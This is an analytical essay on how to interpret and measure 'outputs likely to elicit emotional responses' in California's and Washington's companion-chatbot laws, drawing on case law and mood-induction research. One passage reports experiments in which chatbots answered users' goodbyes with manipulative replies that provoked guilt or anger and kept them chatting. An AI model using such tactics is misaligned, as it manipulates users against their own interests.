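# Measuring whether AI outputs are likely to elicit emotional responses

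## The legal phrase and what depends on it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, regulates companion chatbots, which people can turn to for company as well as for information. It exempts a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, only if the assistant does not keep up a relationship with its user or "generate outputs that are likely to elicit emotional responses in the user." The Washington State Legislature adopted the same phrase in March 2026 in *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225. Whether a company owes its users anything under either law can therefore depend on a prediction about people's feelings, and someone needs a way to check that prediction.

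California and Washington each define a companion chatbot and then list exemptions. The phrase about emotional responses appears only in the exemptions, where it limits who may claim one. It matters for household devices in both states and for business bots in Washington. California's core definition covers an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Washington's is much the same but leaves out social needs. Replika, an app sold as a companion, is covered because of its capabilities, so nobody has to show that it stirs anyone's feelings. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) read California's definition as depending on what a system can do, not on what its maker intended, so that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

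A hypothetical smart speaker runs on a language model and can remember earlier conversations, but its maker ships it with that feature switched off. It tells its owner that the airline has cancelled her flight, plays a recorded lullaby for her daughter, and consoles the owner in a few sentences when she mentions that her own mother died a month ago. The speaker is arguably able to sustain a relationship, which brings it under the core definition, but it does not sustain one. Its exemption therefore depends entirely on whether outputs like these are likely to elicit emotional responses. In the ordinary sense of those words, all three are, although the maker could argue that the speaker did not "generate" the lullaby.

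### What each wording exempts

For voice devices, the two states use the same words, joined by "or", so a device that does either thing loses the exemption. Washington also applies the phrase to bots that a business uses only for customer service, technical assistance, internal research and similar work. Such a bot is exempt if it "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and generate outputs" likely to elicit emotional responses. California has no such condition for business bots, so a bot that a company uses only for customer service is outside SB 243 however upsetting its messages are.

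Washington's "and" is ambiguous. Someone who "does not drink and drive" may still do either one separately. Read the same way, the clause lets a business bot keep its exemption unless it does both things. The clause could also be read as two separate conditions, so that the bot must do neither. The table shows where the two readings give different results. "Covered" means only that this exemption fails; the product must still meet the core definition before any duty applies.

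| Sustains a relationship | Outputs likely to elicit emotional responses | Voice device, both states | Washington business bot, if "and" means both together | Washington business bot, if "and" means neither one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| No | Yes | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Yes | No | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Yes | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |

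*Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action* (Pinto and Nalaschi, 2026), by two lawyers at the firm Troutman, takes the more generous view that a business bot loses the exemption only if it does both. The text gives this view some support, because the drafters wrote "or" for voice devices two items later in the same list, and drafters who use different words close together usually mean different things.

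The core definition supports the same conclusion. A business bot needs an exemption only if it can sustain a relationship, and Pinto and Nalaschi regard the first half of the condition as a restatement of that requirement. If they are right, only the bottom two rows of the table can apply to a business bot. The stricter reading would then exempt nothing, and on the generous reading the emotional test alone would decide every case. An airline's service bot that remembers its frequent flyers would be exempt in Washington if its cancellation notices are unlikely to elicit emotional responses, and covered otherwise.

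This does create a difficulty for the device clause. If being able to sustain a relationship and actually sustaining one are the same thing, the clause exempts no device that needed an exemption. It matters only for a device that could sustain a relationship but doesn't, such as the speaker with its memory off. There too, the exemption depends only on the emotional test. For most products that would rely on the clause, the phrase about emotional responses is therefore the whole condition, not half of it as the wording suggests.

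### What an operator owes without the exemption

SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. An operator without an exemption must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it is human. It must keep and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

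California then raised the stakes without changing the phrase. On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes most of its duties from 1 July. Its chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, including the exemptions, but replaces that law's short list of duties toward known minors with a much longer one. Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must assess risks before release, switch off persistent memory by default, and cap use at one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Losing the exemption will therefore have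 much greater consequences for a family speaker that plays lullabies in late 2027 than it did in early 2026.

Governor Ferguson signed Washington's law on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. They must also stop it from claiming to be human, maintain a protocol for suicidal users, and take reasonable measures against a list of manipulative techniques aimed at minors, such as feigning loneliness when a child tries to leave. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that the law is enforced through the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows suits by the attorney general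 and by private individuals, who can seek injunctions, actual damages and costs. Unlike California's law, Washington's does not set a fixed sum per violation.

### What the drafters left open

Neither legislature defined an emotional response, or specified how to show that one is likely or who has to prove it. SB 243's drafters did consider measurement, since they required operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation," but they included no similar requirement for emotional responses.

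California's legislative record is of limited help. The device exemption was added in amendments of 4 September 2025, six days before the Assembly voted. The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), notes that the amendments "exempted smart speakers and video games" and lost the bill some support. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, was among those that withdrew, and it complained in its letter of an exemption for "smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa products." The Senate's analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025), mentions "several exemptions" without describing them. The following summer, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarised existing law, but shortened the exclusion to standalone voice-activated devices and omitted the emotional condition.

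People close to the bill seem to have read the clause as exempting smart speakers more or less as a class. The law firm ZwillGen read it in nearly the opposite way. In its view, the limits on the exemptions show how far the law extends, and the law covers any system capable of serving a user's social or emotional needs. The two readings differ on whether the law covers a speaker that consoles its owner. The statutory text favours ZwillGen's, since exempting speakers as a class would leave the condition in the clause with no effect.

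Washington's drafts are more informative because the wording changed as the bill moved. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025), as introduced, exempted virtual assistants "without sustained relationship-building or emotional simulation" but had no emotional condition for business systems. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the first rewrite, extended the condition to business systems, still referring to simulation and using "or". The House's engrossed text, an earlier *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), then replaced the core definition with one close to California's, copied California's device exemption word for word, and gave business bots the clause with the "and". None of these versions explains the switch. It looks like borrowing for consistency, though that is a guess.

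Whatever the motive, the switch changed what an examiner would have to measure. An examiner can look for emotional simulation in a transcript by checking whether the machine said it was sad or expressed affection, but whether an output elicits emotion depends on how the person who hears it responds.

Neither law directs an agency to define the phrase, so it is mainly up to the courts that hear enforcement suits to interpret it. Washington courts have had no such suits to hear, because nobody can violate HB 2225 before January 2027. Eichen and Leong's account of the exemptions in California's SB 243, written nine months after the law took effect, lists the exemption for stand-alone voice assistants but cites no ruling or guidance on its terms.

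### Emotion in the words and emotion in the listener

Expressed emotion is the emotion carried by the wording of a text, regardless of what any reader feels. Perceived emotion is the emotion a reader says the text or its author conveys. Elicited emotion, also called felt emotion, is what the reader feels because of the text. "Your flight has been cancelled" neither expresses nor conveys emotion, but the reader may be furious. A consoling message expresses sympathy, and the reader may recognise that sympathy but feel no comfort, or feel worse because it came from a machine. The statutes refer only to elicited emotion, so a score for expressed or perceived emotion is at best indirect evidence of what they cover.

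Psychologists commonly describe a feeling on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm the person is. Anger about the flight is unpleasant and high in arousal. A lullaby that works is pleasant and lowers the child's arousal. Neither law limits "emotional responses" to unpleasant feelings or strong excitement, so a test that measured only agitation would miss calming responses, which the phrase plainly covers.

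Any such test can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Validity is how well a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the maker runs every output through a program that counts emotional words. The program will return the same number for the same sentence each time, so it is perfectly reliable. But it will give the cancellation notice a zero, which is useless as a measure of what the owner felt.

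### The complaint about vagueness

Pinto and Nalaschi criticise this phrase in particular, calling the requirement undefined and potentially vague. They point out that Washington's bill does not specify what counts as emotional, who should measure it, or how. Others have made similar criticisms of neighbouring provisions. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told legislators that terms such as "suggestive dialogue" would make compliance "a guessing game", and asked for objective, testable requirements tied to product features. In California, the trade group TechNet questioned whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a user's social needs.

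One reply is that the law relies on many undefined standards, and courts mostly manage to apply them. Juries decide whether a driver took reasonable care without a formula for care. SB 243 makes the duty to disclose depend on whether "a reasonable person" would be misled, Oregon's chatbot law has a similar test, and Adam's Law refers to severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child." A judge could treat the emotional clause the same way, using the evidence and common experience, without laboratory tests, to decide whether an ordinary user would probably be moved by the speaker's output.

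That is a fair answer to the claim that courts could do nothing with the phrase, but a weaker defence of this wording. The clause refers to "the user", not a reasonable person, and the user may be a woman whose mother has just died. It also sets no minimum intensity. Adam's Law requires psychological harm to be severe and limits private suits over emotional harm to "serious emotional distress", but the exemption refers only to "emotional responses", which on its face includes a moment's irritation about a flight. Under that literal reading, hardly any speaker would qualify for the exemption. Courts generally avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect, so a judge would have to supply a minimum that the legislature did not.

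A jury judges one conversation after the fact, but a manufacturer has to decide before release whether a device that will produce millions of different sentences is exempt. Asking what a reasonable person would feel helps the manufacturer only if ordinary people respond to the same words in roughly the same way, and whether they do is an empirical question.

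## Turning the phrase into a quantity

Before anyone can find out whether ordinary people respond alike to the same words, somebody has to decide what to count. The obvious candidate is the elicitation rate: the share of a stated group of users whose felt response to an output exceeds the neutral baseline by a stated amount. The neutral baseline is the response to a comparison text with no emotional content, such as the time of day. In symbols:

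*p*(*y*, *c*) = Pr[ Δ(*u*, *y*, *c*) ≥ *d* ], for a user *u* picked at random from the population *P*

The output is *y*, for instance the sentences in which the speaker consoles its owner. The context *c* is everything else that could matter, such as what the user has just said, the earlier turns, and whether the words arrive as speech or text. Δ(*u*, *y*, *c*) is the size of the difference between what user *u* feels after the output and what they would have felt, in the same context, after the neutral text. It ignores direction, because a child calmed by a lullaby and a mother angered by a notice have both responded. The smallest difference that counts is *d*. If *P* contains a million users and Δ would be at least *d* for 300,000 of them, then *p* is 0.3.

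Even with a perfect instrument, the rate is partly an inference, because Δ compares a person's response to the condolence with how they would have responded to the time of day instead, and only one of the two can happen. Researchers can give the two texts to two groups, but the groups' ratings do not determine *p*. Suppose half of those who read the neutral text rate their mood 4 out of 10 and half rate it 6, and those who read the condolence give the same ratings. The condolence may have changed nobody's mood, or it may have raised every 4 to a 6 and lowered every 6 to a 4. With *d* set at one point, *p* is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Questioning the same people before and after the message avoids this problem, but the first question may influence the second answer.

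### What the statutes leave open

California's act does not define "user". Washington's act defines a user as a natural person who interacts with an AI companion chatbot for personal use. This is circular when applied to the exemptions, because they help decide whether a bot is a companion chatbot. Also, an employee who consults an internal research bot is hardly using it for personal purposes, so on a literal reading such a bot may have no users in whom to elicit an emotional response.

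A harder problem is that a chatbot writes each reply for one person. Its condolences, unlike a television advertisement, reach only people who have just mentioned a death. The relevant *P* is therefore the set of users who would arrive at context *c*. Volunteers asked to imagine a bereavement are a different population, since most of them are not in mourning, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from them.

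Courts in consumer cases are already strict about context. In *Darren Millam v. Energizer Brands, LLC*, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found a consumer survey inadequate because the circumstances it tested differed from those in dispute, including in formatting. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Magnamail Pty Ltd* (2026), a Federal Court of Australia case about a mail-order firm's prize letters, the copies in the court file did not show the print at its real size. The judge let a manager testify about the size and admitted some of the originals. The equivalent for a speaker would be the actual voice, heard after the same preceding turns.

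The test must also specify which emotions count. Including every emotion would cover even the amusement people feel when a speaker tells a good joke. But a test limited to warmth and attachment would miss the reactions described in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). In experiments on manipulative replies to a user's goodbye, people reported anger, guilt or feeling creeped out by the more aggressive ones. They also stayed and exchanged more messages than people who got ordinary replies. The manipulative replies used much the same tactics that Washington forbids with minors.

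Strength enters the formula as *d*. Duration is implicit in Δ, because people's answers depend on when they are asked how they feel. Asking ten seconds after the message can pick up a brief feeling, while asking the next morning picks up only feelings that have lasted.

The choice of comparison matters most for bad news. An airline bot's cancellation notice upsets passengers a good deal more than a message giving the time of day, but it may upset them no more than the same news on the departures board, since they are angry about the flight. An airline would argue that the cancellation elicited the response and the bot only delivered the news. The word "elicit" does not rule that argument out. But the maker of a companion bot that breaks sad news tenderly could make the same argument, even though the tenderness may be what worried the legislators.

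The last choice is the unit of measurement. The statutory phrase refers to "outputs", but the exemption covers a whole device, so the likelihood for single outputs has to be converted into a likelihood for the device. Suppose each of a speaker's remarks has a 1 per cent chance of eliciting a response, and a user hears 300 of them in a year. If the reactions were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Real reactions cluster in sensitive people, which lowers the figure, but a device with no single "likely" output could still be nearly certain to elicit a response from its user eventually. Consumer law tends to take the larger unit. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, said it would examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". This approach has an extra justification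 for chatbots, because the system wrote half of the context for its next reply.

### Three readings of "likely"

Once *p* has a value, a court has to decide whether it is high enough. Different lawmakers and judges have taken "likely" to require more than half, a substantial share, or only a real chance.

The common dictionary meaning of "likely" is a probability of more than half. Washington and California, the two states that share the chatbot phrase, have already given the word different thresholds in their laws on confining sexually violent offenders. Washington's *RCW 71.09.020* uses the dictionary meaning, so a person is likely to reoffend if he "more probably than not" will. California's law has no such definition. In *People v. Superior Court (Ghilotti)* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that "likely" requires "a serious and well-founded risk", which is much more than a mere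 possibility but need not exceed 50 per cent. The court noted that legal dictionaries let the word range from possible to probable, and that California's legislators write "more likely than not" when they mean it. *Ghilotti* dealt with the first screening of offenders, and the court extended its reading to the trial in *People v. Roberge*.

Under American consumer law, the usual test for deceptive advertising is whether a substantial share of consumers is likely to be misled. The leading California case is *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble Co* (2003), decided by the state's Court of Appeal. Lavie was hospitalized with gastrointestinal bleeding after taking the painkiller Aleve, and sued over the advertised claim that it was gentler to the stomach lining than aspirin. The Attorney General urged the court to judge the advertisements by their effect on the least sophisticated consumer. The court refused,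 and held that an advertisement is likely to deceive if it is probable that "a significant portion" of the public, or of the consumers it targets, could be misled while acting reasonably. The Ninth Circuit applied the same test in *Peacock v. Pabst Brewing Company*. A significant portion can be well under half, since the FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers.

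Australian judges have set the lowest threshold for "likely". The Australian Consumer Law forbids conduct that is likely to mislead or deceive, and Pearce (2023), in *The target audience test for misleading or deceptive conduct in Australian law*, lists it as settled that a real or not remote chance is enough. Svantesson, writing on the same provision, adds that the chance need not exceed fifty per cent. Pearce finds it still unclear, after five decades of decisions, whether judges should picture one hypothetical representative of the audience or its many ordinary members, and, if the members, whether a small number is enough. The choice affects *p*, because if the representative is the median member, she is moved only when at least half of the audience is, which makes the test very close to "more than half".

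The court in *Ghilotti* interpreted "likely" in light of the statute's purpose, and a court could do the same with the chatbot phrase. The purposes that Washington's legislators wrote into the act concern emotional dependency and self-harm, especially among minors. A judge who took those findings seriously would probably look for strong or lasting responses, which would raise *d*, and then accept a smaller share of users, which would lower the required *p*. If a moment's sadness counted as a response, a judge might instead require a majority of users, because a one-in-five chance of brief sadness is not a serious danger in the way that a one-in-five chance of a violent crime is. It therefore makes little sense to set either number alone.

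Consumer law also has a test that is hard to apply to emotional responses. Judges disregard people who misunderstand an advertisement unreasonably, such as those who think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. They can do so because a belief can be checked against the facts. A court could disregard grief at a harmless remark for being rare, but it would have trouble calling the grief unreasonable, because grief is not a factual mistake.

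### A worked example

Suppose we want to know whether a condolence message is likely to elicit an emotional response. In this invented example, 100 people who have told an assistant about a death in the family read the message. Of these, 62 report at least a slight change in how they feel, including 18 who report a strong change. For 4 of those 18, the strong change lasts to the next day. The example defines a substantial share as at least 15 per cent of readers and a real chance as at least 2 per cent.

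| What counts as a response | Readers out of 100 | More than half | Substantial share (15%) | Real chance (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 62 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A strong change | 18 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A change that lasts to the next day | 4 | No | No | Yes |

The maker's lawyer would argue for the bottom row and the first verdict column, while the plaintiff's lawyer would argue for the top row and the last verdict column. Both readings would be consistent with the statute.

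The other choices can also change the answer. Suppose ten of the readers lost someone within the past month, and nine of those ten reacted strongly, making up half of all the strong reactions. The rate of strong reactions among the recently bereaved is then 90 per cent, which counts as likely on every reading of the word. Among the other ninety readers it is 10 per cent, which counts only if "likely" means "a real chance". Or suppose 100 similar people read a weather report, and 40 of them also report a slight change because a question about feelings prompts people to find some. Leaving sampling error aside, the condolence itself may then account for as few as 22 of the 62 reported changes, and the "yes" in the top left of the table may no longer hold.

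### What an emotion is

All of this assumes that an output can have a tendency to elicit emotion. Whether that is true depends partly on what an emotion is, which psychologists disagree about.

The basic-emotion account, associated with Paul Ekman, holds that people share a small set of inborn emotions, such as anger, fear, sadness and disgust. Each has its own typical triggers, bodily changes and facial expression. This account is the most convenient for a regulator because it lists which emotions count and suggests that emotional responses have measurable signs. If loss is a universal trigger for sadness, a message about loss should have some power to sadden almost anyone. But the account also allows for learned triggers, and a sentence can trigger an emotion only in someone who understands it.

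Appraisal theorists such as Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus hold that emotions arise from how people evaluate an event, including whether it helps or harms their goals, who is responsible, and whether they can cope. The same flight cancellation notice can enrage a woman on her way to her sister's wedding, delight a colleague who was dreading the trip, and leave a passenger with a flexible ticket feeling almost nothing. The theory makes these reactions predictable from readers' goals together with the text. Someone who knew how many passengers wanted to travel, and how badly, could estimate the rate of emotional reactions quite well.

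Constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell start from the valence and arousal that a person feels at every moment. On their account, the person constructs an emotion from these sensations using the concepts she has learned and the situation she is in, so anger has no fixed signature. This account is the hardest to fit with a threshold, because no clear line separates having an emotional response from not having one. Any output might shift someone's feelings a little, so whether it counts depends almost entirely on the choice of *d*. Measuring the response can also change it; for example, a questionnaire that offers the word "comforted" may help a reader turn a vague sense of ease into comfort.

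### Whether an output can have the property

The worry raised by appraisal theory can be answered by treating an output's tendency to elicit emotion as a disposition, meaning a tendency to produce an effect under certain conditions. Many ordinary properties are dispositions. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but, in ordinary amounts, harmless to people. Toxicity is still a property of the substance, and toxicologists commonly express it as the dose that kills half of a stated test population. An output can likewise have an elicitation rate relative to a stated population and context. None of the three accounts of emotion rules this out, but they differ over how far a rate found in one group will carry over to another. It should carry over further if triggers are universal than if everything depends on goals or learned concepts.

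The comparison with poison is imperfect because a consoling phrase, unlike arsenic, can lose its effect as people become familiar with it. One that moves someone the first time may sound canned by the tenth. An elicitation rate for a sentence probably goes out of date, so anyone who quotes one should give the date as well as the population.

A harder test is a sentence that is neutral to almost everybody. Suppose the speaker's owner put a lunch with her mother in her calendar, and her mother then died. A month after the death, the speaker tells her, "You have one event today: lunch with Mum at one," and she is devastated. Of 100,000 people who hear a reminder like this, perhaps 40 have lost their mother since they made the date (again an invented figure). The rate is at most about 0.04 per cent, too low for any of the three readings, but among those 40 people it may be close to 100 per cent.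 Both figures are true of the same sentence because a disposition can vary with the population, just as chocolate is harmless to people and poisonous to dogs. But a court needs one answer, and the dispositional account alone does not determine which population to use.

A sensible rule would be to choose the population by the information the system had. If the speaker had only the calendar entry, the population is everyone with such an entry, and the reminder is unlikely to elicit much emotion. If the owner had mentioned her mother's death a minute earlier, that remark is part of *c*. Nearly everyone who reaches that context is bereaved, so the rate is high. Consumer law draws a similar line. The court in *Lavie* would judge an advertisement by its effect on a vulnerable group only if the advertiser had targeted that group. The Ninth Circuit rejected claims against Apple because misunderstanding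 by an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of consumers is not enough, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Gives Companies Facing False Advertising Class Actions a Critical Defense*. The objection to this rule is that neither chatbot law mentions the information the system had. Both refer only to "the user", and the owner is the user.

The rule gives makers a workable test, but the rate is still flawed because it measures how many people pass *d* but not how far past it they go. With *d* set low, a joke that slightly amuses 60 users in 100 scores far above a reminder that devastates one. Raising *d* until only serious distress counts would put the reminder ahead, but the rate would then be so small that a maker would need a very large number of users to estimate it.

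## How psychologists elicit emotion and how well it works

*Emotion Elicitation* (Uhrig, Trautmann and colleagues, 2016) traces psychologists' use of film clips to elicit emotion back to 1930, when a researcher studied how anger, fear and sexual arousal affect blood pressure. In most methods since then, participants rate their feelings, spend a few minutes on something meant to change them, and rate them again. Other participants, or the same ones at another time, go through a version without the emotional content. The procedure has worked if feelings change more than they do after the neutral version, and the elicitation rate requires the same comparison.

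### What the participant does

Film is the most familiar method. *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* (Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, 2019) used four minutes of *The Lion King* in which the cub finds his father dead to make people sad. The cheerful group watched a comic song from the same film, and the neutral group watched a documentary about magnets. Other laboratories use a nature film or a screensaver of coloured shapes as the neutral version. Another method is music. Participants listen to a piece that suits the intended mood, often with their eyes closed and with instructions to let the mood take hold. The same experiment used Barber's *Adagio for Strings* for sadness and a piece by Steve Reich that earlier listeners had rated as neutral.

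To elicit emotion with pictures, psychologists show participants a series of photographs for a few seconds each. *How does this make you feel?* (Zhang, Yu and Barrett, 2014) showed students 36 pleasant or 36 unpleasant photographs over three minutes, with music, and later 36 bland ones with calmer music. The same students also spent ten minutes writing about the angriest or funniest experience of their own they could think of, read it aloud, and then listened to the recording while trying to relive it. The neutral version had the same steps but used an uneventful memory. For the imagined scenarios, the students closed their eyes, listened to a script about a birthday surprise, a stranger cutting in line or, for the neutral version, a walk down a street, and then pictured the scene for 20 seconds.

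The Velten procedure uses only sentences. In 1968 Emmett Velten asked people to read statements about themselves, such as "I have too many bad things in my life", and to try to feel the mood each suggested. His neutral group read facts such as "Utah is the Beehive State." Only the emotional statements were about the reader, so some of the difference between the groups could come from thinking about oneself. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues therefore wrote neutral sentences about the reader, such as "I buy groceries just like everyone else".

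In a staged situation, the experimenter does something real to the participant, such as handing her an unexpected present, telling her that she did badly on a test, or insulting her. The comparison group gets no present, or a neutral test result. *Experimental inductions of emotional states and their effectiveness* (Gerrards-Hesse, Spies and Hesse, 1994) reviewed nearly 250 studies and found that gifts worked very well for producing elation, and that success-or-failure feedback was a good way to lower people's mood. These methods come closest to a conversation with a chatbot, because the participant is dealing with someone who responds to her. But they are expensive and usually depend on deception, so researchers use them less.

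### Choosing the material in advance

Researchers seldom rely on their own sense of what is moving, so they first have a separate group rate the material and then publish the average ratings, which psychologists call norms. The International Affective Picture System, or IAPS, is a library of photographs with norms for valence and arousal, so other experimenters can choose pictures that people found very unpleasant and exciting. The Affective Norms for English Words, or ANEW, provides the same kind of norms for about a thousand single words. ANEW is less useful for chatbots than it sounds, because a rating for "lunch" alone doesn't predict how "lunch with Mum" will affect someone whose mother has died.

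James Gross and Robert Levenson published the best-known selection of emotional film clips in 1995. They had 494 students rate 78 clips between them, then scored each clip for intensity and distinctness. Intensity was the average strength of the emotion that the clip was meant to produce. Distinctness was the share of viewers who felt that emotion at least one point more strongly than any other. Gross and Levenson put the two scores on a common scale, added them, and kept the two clips with the highest totals for each emotion. A court that read the chatbot phrase as covering only certain emotions would need evidence of distinctness as well as intensity, and distinctness is harder to show. *The influence of an induced negative emotional state on autobiographical memory coherence* reports an experiment in which happy and sad film clips shifted the whole range of emotions that the researchers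 asked about.

Norming matters because a writer's intention is a poor guide to what readers feel. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues describe an earlier test of 84 Velten statements, in which readers' ratings put only 52 in the third of the ranking where the researchers expected them. It is just as hard to judge whether a statement is neutral. When 106 people rated the team's own statements on a nine-point scale with 5 as the midpoint, "From time to time I use the internet for finding information" averaged 6.5, while the openly cheerful statements averaged only 6.8. Someone who relied on intuition to choose a neutral comparison for a chatbot's reply could easily choose one that people rather like.

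### How large the effects are

Psychologists usually report these results in standard deviations. They subtract the average rating after the neutral material from the average after the emotional material, then divide by the typical spread of people's ratings. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

By that standard, induction works. *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (Westermann, Spies and colleagues, 1996) combined 250 effects from 11 procedures and found that a film or story worked best, especially when the experimenter explicitly told people to enter the mood. The largest review, *The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020), covers 874 samples and 53,509 people and found an average effect of 1.32. *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo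 and colleagues, 2019) pooled 45 studies of film clips with 6,675 participants. Unpleasant clips changed valence by 1.69 standard deviations and pleasant clips by 1.22. In the 21 studies that also measured arousal, unpleasant clips changed it by 1.77 and pleasant ones by 1.34.

If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an effect of 1.22 means that about 89 per cent of people who watch a pleasant clip feel better than the average person who watches a neutral one. Half of the neutral group also feel better than that average, so 89 per cent is not the elicitation rate. About 59 per cent of the pleasant group score more than one standard deviation above the neutral average, compared with 16 per cent of the neutral group. Neither comparison shows how many people's feelings the clip changed.

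Results also vary widely around these averages. In the film studies, more than 93 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The ranking of the methods also differs between reviews. Film came first in Westermann and colleagues' review, but when Zhang and colleagues averaged the figures from a 2011 meta-analysis by Heather Lench and others, they got 1.23 for music, 1.08 for pictures, 0.94 for film and only 0.24 for real-life manipulations.

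Uhrig and colleagues compared pictures and films. They showed 144 students single photographs for six seconds, sets of three photographs for two seconds each, and six-second film clips, and analysed data from 139 of them. On a nine-point scale, the students' mood averaged 6.3 before the experiment. After unpleasant material it averaged 3.0 for single photographs and 3.8 for clips, a weaker effect for film that the researchers had not expected. They suspect that six seconds is too short for a scene to build; Gross and Levenson's clips averaged about two and a half minutes. After pleasant material of any kind, mood averaged 6.4, almost the same as before the experiment.

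### Where induction fails

Pleasant feelings are generally harder to produce than unpleasant ones. Joseph and colleagues' average was 1.59 for negative feelings and 0.91 for positive ones, according to Mageras, McGinn and Quigley (2026), in *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness*. One reason is that volunteers tend to arrive in a fairly good mood, so their mood has less room to rise than to fall. Rebecca Ferrer and colleagues' 2015 review of internet-based procedures, covering 26 studies and 89 effects, found that people could be made sad, angry, afraid or disgusted through a screen, but found no reliable effect on happiness. Only three studies had tried to induce happiness, so this is weak evidence that such procedures fail to do so. In a later experiment, in *Empathy strengthens the effect of emotion on beauty*, a happy video raised happiness by 0.58 points out of 10, while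 a sad one raised sadness by 1.85.

Recalling happy memories has a mixed record too. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies and found changes of 0.92 in negative feelings and 0.70 in positive ones. But in one experiment it describes, 124 people chose the songs they associated most strongly with happy memories and wrote about those memories. Their positive feelings rose from 2.74 to 2.78 on a five-point scale.

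Mageras and colleagues' own experiment is the most useful for choosing a threshold, because they counted how many individual viewers responded. They showed 166 people online a cheerful or uplifting scene from a well-known film. Average happiness rose from 65.4 to 70.9 on a 100-point scale. The film worked on 13 per cent of viewers if success means a rise of at least 20 points, and on 43 per cent if it means a rise of at least 10 per cent over the viewer's starting level. There was no neutral film for comparison, so these shares may include people whose happiness would have risen anyway.

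The published effect size for that experiment is 0.43, which is the average rise divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Dividing the same rise by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves gives about 0.21. Both calculations are legitimate, and papers often don't make clear which one they report. A rule with a minimum of 0.3 standard deviations, for example, would have to specify which standard deviation to use, because this film would pass under the first calculation and fail under the second.

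The neutral version can distort results as well. In the second of Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues' experiments, people who watched the magnets and listened to neutral music became less cheerful by 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 4, while the happy group rose by 0.62. The neutral group's decline therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the gap between the groups. A neutral version can also make the gap too small. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues point out that many neutral films are relaxing, and relaxation is pleasant, so the difference between them and a pleasant film is smaller. A company could use this to lower its speaker's score by comparing it with something soothing.

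### Reading alone

Most chatbot output is text, and there is much less evidence on reading than on film. Westermann and colleagues ranked films and stories first, but they counted the two as one procedure, so the ranking doesn't show how well reading a story elicits emotion.

Single sentences score remarkably well at eliciting emotion, but the scores may overstate their effect. The 106 people who rated Velten statements tried to experience each one as though it were happening to them, then reported how they had felt while reading it. Their ratings averaged 3.15 for negative statements and 5.74 for neutral facts, 1.83 standard deviations apart. Positive statements differed from neutral facts by 0.85 standard deviations. These results would make a gloomy sentence at least as strong as a gloomy film, which is hard to believe. A reader of "I feel worthless" could easily report the emotion she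 perceives in the sentence instead of her own. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues raise the related concern that reading may bring emotional ideas to mind without eliciting the emotion.

The second experiment partly supports these doubts. All 445 participants watched a film clip and then listened to music. During the music, some read the best Velten statements from the first experiment, while others closed their eyes and tried to enter the mood. Reading the statements did not detectably strengthen the mood. In the sad groups, people who closed their eyes became, if anything, sadder than those who read. The statements could still have an effect on their own, because the experiment tested only whether they added to the effect of the film, the music and the instructions.

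*Plain Texts as an Online Mood-Induction Procedure* provides better evidence that text alone can move people. It tested six short passages online against two control groups. The passages changed mood in the intended direction, and the negative ones worked better than the positive ones. Readers' moods also showed in how pleasant they found uncommon words, a measure that is harder to fake because few people would guess its purpose.

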